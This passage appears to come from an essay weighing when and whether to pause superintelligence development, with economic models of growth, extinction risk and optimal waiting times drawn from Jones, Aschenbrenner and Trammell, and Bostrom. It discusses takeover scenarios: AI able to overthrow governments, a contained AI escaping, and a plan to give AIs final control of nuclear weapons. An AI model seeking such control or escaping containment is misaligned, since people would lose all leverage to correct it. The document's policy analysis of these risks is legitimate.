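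Under the plan, governments give AIs final control over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power around 2040, once everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned. Elected leaders continue to make ordinary policy. An aligned AI could then refuse to help with a coup. But as Zvi observes, people would have no leverage over the AIs after that, so a mistake about alignment would be permanent. Kokotajlo estimates that the risk of total catastrophe is roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan, but he supports the plan because he considers every alternative worse.

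### Is it too early to pause?

In Patel's discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil thought it was too early to pause. One argument for having developers pause later is that people don't yet understand what is at stake, so they might waste a pause that began now or end it before it achieved anything.

If full automation arrives in 2040 anyway, as Erdil forecasts, an agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040 would delay very little, yet people would still bear the burden of inspections and controls throughout the 2030s. Zvi accepts that this burden would be real and that the agreement would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. But Erdil doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion before 2029, and governments that waited for clear evidence of one might have only months to negotiate.

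Christiano argues that companies need to slow down now so that they can stop later. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates a one-in-three chance that within a year, without a slowdown, AI will be capable of overthrowing the government. He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This is a good answer to Erdil if security takes years to build, because companies that wait for better evidence would then be unable to act on it.

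Some proposals would sacrifice less than a full pause. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose having auditors check how AI companies use their computing power, and moving much of it from research on more capable AI to other uses. In their example, the share used for such research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too little on its own. But the cap would also help abundance while it delayed danger, because customers would get more use out of existing AI.

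In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a similar shift of resources, but only after automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. They aren't sure even this would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend preparations that would be useful either way, such as better verification technology. Anthropic has also asked for the option to slow down or pause, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

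Buterin suggests that people who disagree about AI could agree in advance on what would change their minds, such as unemployment above 25% or an extraordinarily severe pandemic. Sceptics could accept these triggers because they expect them never to be met. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already ignored several supposed red lines. Unemployment would also be a late signal if an intelligence explosion began inside a laboratory.

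### How much risk is abundance worth?

None of this settles whether people should want to wait. The economist Charles Jones (2024) studies that question in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simplest version of his model, using AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a yearly risk *δ* of human extinction. Society can stop using AI after *T* years, keep the consumption it has reached and face no further risk. It chooses *T* to maximise

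e^(−*δT*) · *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

where *c*₀ is today's consumption and *u* measures how much well-being people get from a given amount of consumption. The first factor is the chance of surviving.

Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* but costs a risk *δ* of losing something worth *v*. Society should therefore continue as long as *g* is greater than *δv*, and stop when

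*v* = *g*/*δ*.

Jones takes *v* to be about 6 today. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. At first, the growth from another year of AI is worth 10% of a year's consumption and the risk is equivalent to losing 6%, so society goes ahead. As people get richer, *v* rises, and they stop when it reaches 10 because the risk then cancels out the gain.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of *u*, which economists write as *γ*. If *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and *v* rises slowly, as 6 + ln(*c*/*c*₀). To reach 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and *v* equals 7*c*/*c*₀ − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

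| Curvature *γ* | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2.4% |

With the same growth and the same yearly risk, one society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and reaches a tenfold rise in wealth, while another stops before it is even twice as rich. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/*δ*, would be 5, and neither society would start.

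Faster growth doesn't necessarily make much difference. Suppose output doubles every year and the yearly hazard is 5.4%, as Christiano's three-year forecast implies. With *γ* = 1, society would continue for nearly ten years and accept a total risk of about 41%, but with *γ* = 2, it would stop after one year. Even unlimited consumption would then justify a one-time risk of at most 1 in 7, because well-being could never rise more than a sixth above today's level.

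The case for hurrying AI depends more on lengthening lives by curing disease than on producing more goods. Suppose people face a 1% chance of death each year and also discount the future by 1% a year. If AI halves their chance of death, the value of their future rises by a third even if they get no richer, and AI would be worth a one-time extinction risk of up to 25%. Jones finds that medical progress makes large risks much easier to justify, because its benefits and the danger are both measured in lives.

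### Can growth reduce the danger?

Jones's society becomes safe as soon as it stops. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, 2024) considers a world that is already in danger and gives two reasons why faster growth could make it safer.

One is that people would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the yearly hazard *h* depends only on the level of technology *q*, and technology grows at rate *g*, the hazard adds up to

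(1/*g*) ∫ *h*(*q*) d*q*/*q*.

Growing twice as fast halves the total risk, but this helps people reach safety only if the hazard eventually falls as technology improves. It could fall because richer people are willing to give up more for safety.

Suppose that the hazard is *kq*^*α**x*^*β*, where *x* is the share of their possible consumption that people keep. They give up the rest for safety, for example by forgoing profitable but dangerous products. If *γ* = 2, *α* = 1, *β* = 2 and people place a fixed value on survival, the best *x* is proportional to *q*^(−2/3). When technology improves eightfold, *x* falls to a quarter of its earlier value. People still consume twice as much as before, and the hazard halves, because 8 × (¼)² = ½.

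In the full model, the hazard can rise while people are too poor to sacrifice much for safety, then fall once they are rich. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

This is the best theoretical argument for growing quickly through a dangerous period, but it assumes that whoever sets policy cares about everyone's survival. A company that fears its rival may spend almost nothing on safety, however rich it is. The argument also assumes that the technology makes people richer. An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory could raise the danger before it raised anyone's income, so people would face greater risk without having more to spend on reducing it.

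Aschenbrenner and Trammell also recognise that rapid change can itself create dangers. For AI, much depends on whether safety research needs calendar time or mainly needs help from better AI. Kokotajlo thinks that people alone might not solve alignment in ten years, but a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed might solve it in a few. That would be a reason to keep improving AI up to the ceiling and then wait.

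### How long should people now alive wait?

Nick Bostrom (2026) gives more weight to the harm done by delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine.

Suppose people have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that low death rate, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Building superintelligence would lengthen the average life if

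(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is the risk that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any *p* below about 97%. Very few people would accept such a gamble, and many would deny that a thousandth year is worth as much as the next one. Bostrom therefore also considers cases in which people discount distant years or value additional years less.

This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If waiting makes it safer, people should wait until the extra safety no longer makes up for the deaths in the meantime. A simple model shows how long that could take. Suppose a fraction *m* of people die each year and the risk from superintelligence, initially *p*₀, falls at a rate *λ*. Someone's chance of living to see superintelligence and then surviving it is

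e^(−*mt*) · (1 − *p*₀e^(−*λt*)).

This is highest when the remaining risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *λ*), where *m* is the share of people who die each year and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the risk falls. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait until it reaches 7%, which takes about ten and a half years.

The same formula works for someone who wants humanity to have a long future but doesn't mind which people are in it. For them, ordinary deaths don't count against waiting, but the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation does. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The table uses an invented figure of 0.1% a year for the total risk from such dangers.

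| Yearly fall in the risk from superintelligence | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's long future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 years | 0 years |
| 1% | 0 years | 79 years |
| 3% | 0 years | 61 years |
| 10% | 10.5 years | 30 years |
| 30% | 7 years | 14 years |

If safety improves by 3% a year, someone who cares only about people now alive should not wait at all, while someone who cares about all future generations should wait 61 years, even if they agree on every fact about AI. If waiting doesn't make AI safer, neither has a reason to wait.

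The best wait also depends on age. An 80-year-old with a 6% yearly chance of dying would not wait even if the risk from AI fell by 10% a year. Bostrom finds that prioritizing the worst off shortens the best wait, since many of them have little time left.

How long it is worth waiting also depends on how safe the wait is. If the risk from superintelligence falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people now alive is ten and a half years. An additional 1% chance each year that the treaty fails or a contained AI escapes, with fatal results, shortens it to less than three. Under many of the assumptions he considers, Bostrom favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. *AI 2040* has the same sequence but a much longer pause.

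Kokotajlo's estimates imply that even people who care only about themselves should want to delay superintelligence. He thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not on the present course, and about 15% likely under the plan for a ten-year delay. At today's death rate, about 7% of people would die during those ten years. With the delay, a person would then have about a 79% chance of living to see superintelligence and surviving it, compared with less than 50% without it. But if the delay only reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 3%, it would lower that person's chance from 95% to 90%.

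These figures assume that AI below the ceiling does nothing for people's health. If it could halve the death rate, fewer people would die during the wait, and the best wait in the ten-and-a-half-year case would lengthen to about 17 years. *AI 2040* predicts that genius-level AI will cure many diseases in the 2030s. If so, people would give up little by waiting for superintelligence. If Moll and Imas's slower forecasts also hold for medicine, about 60 million people would still die each year, and the argument for waiting would depend almost entirely on how much safer the delay made superintelligence.
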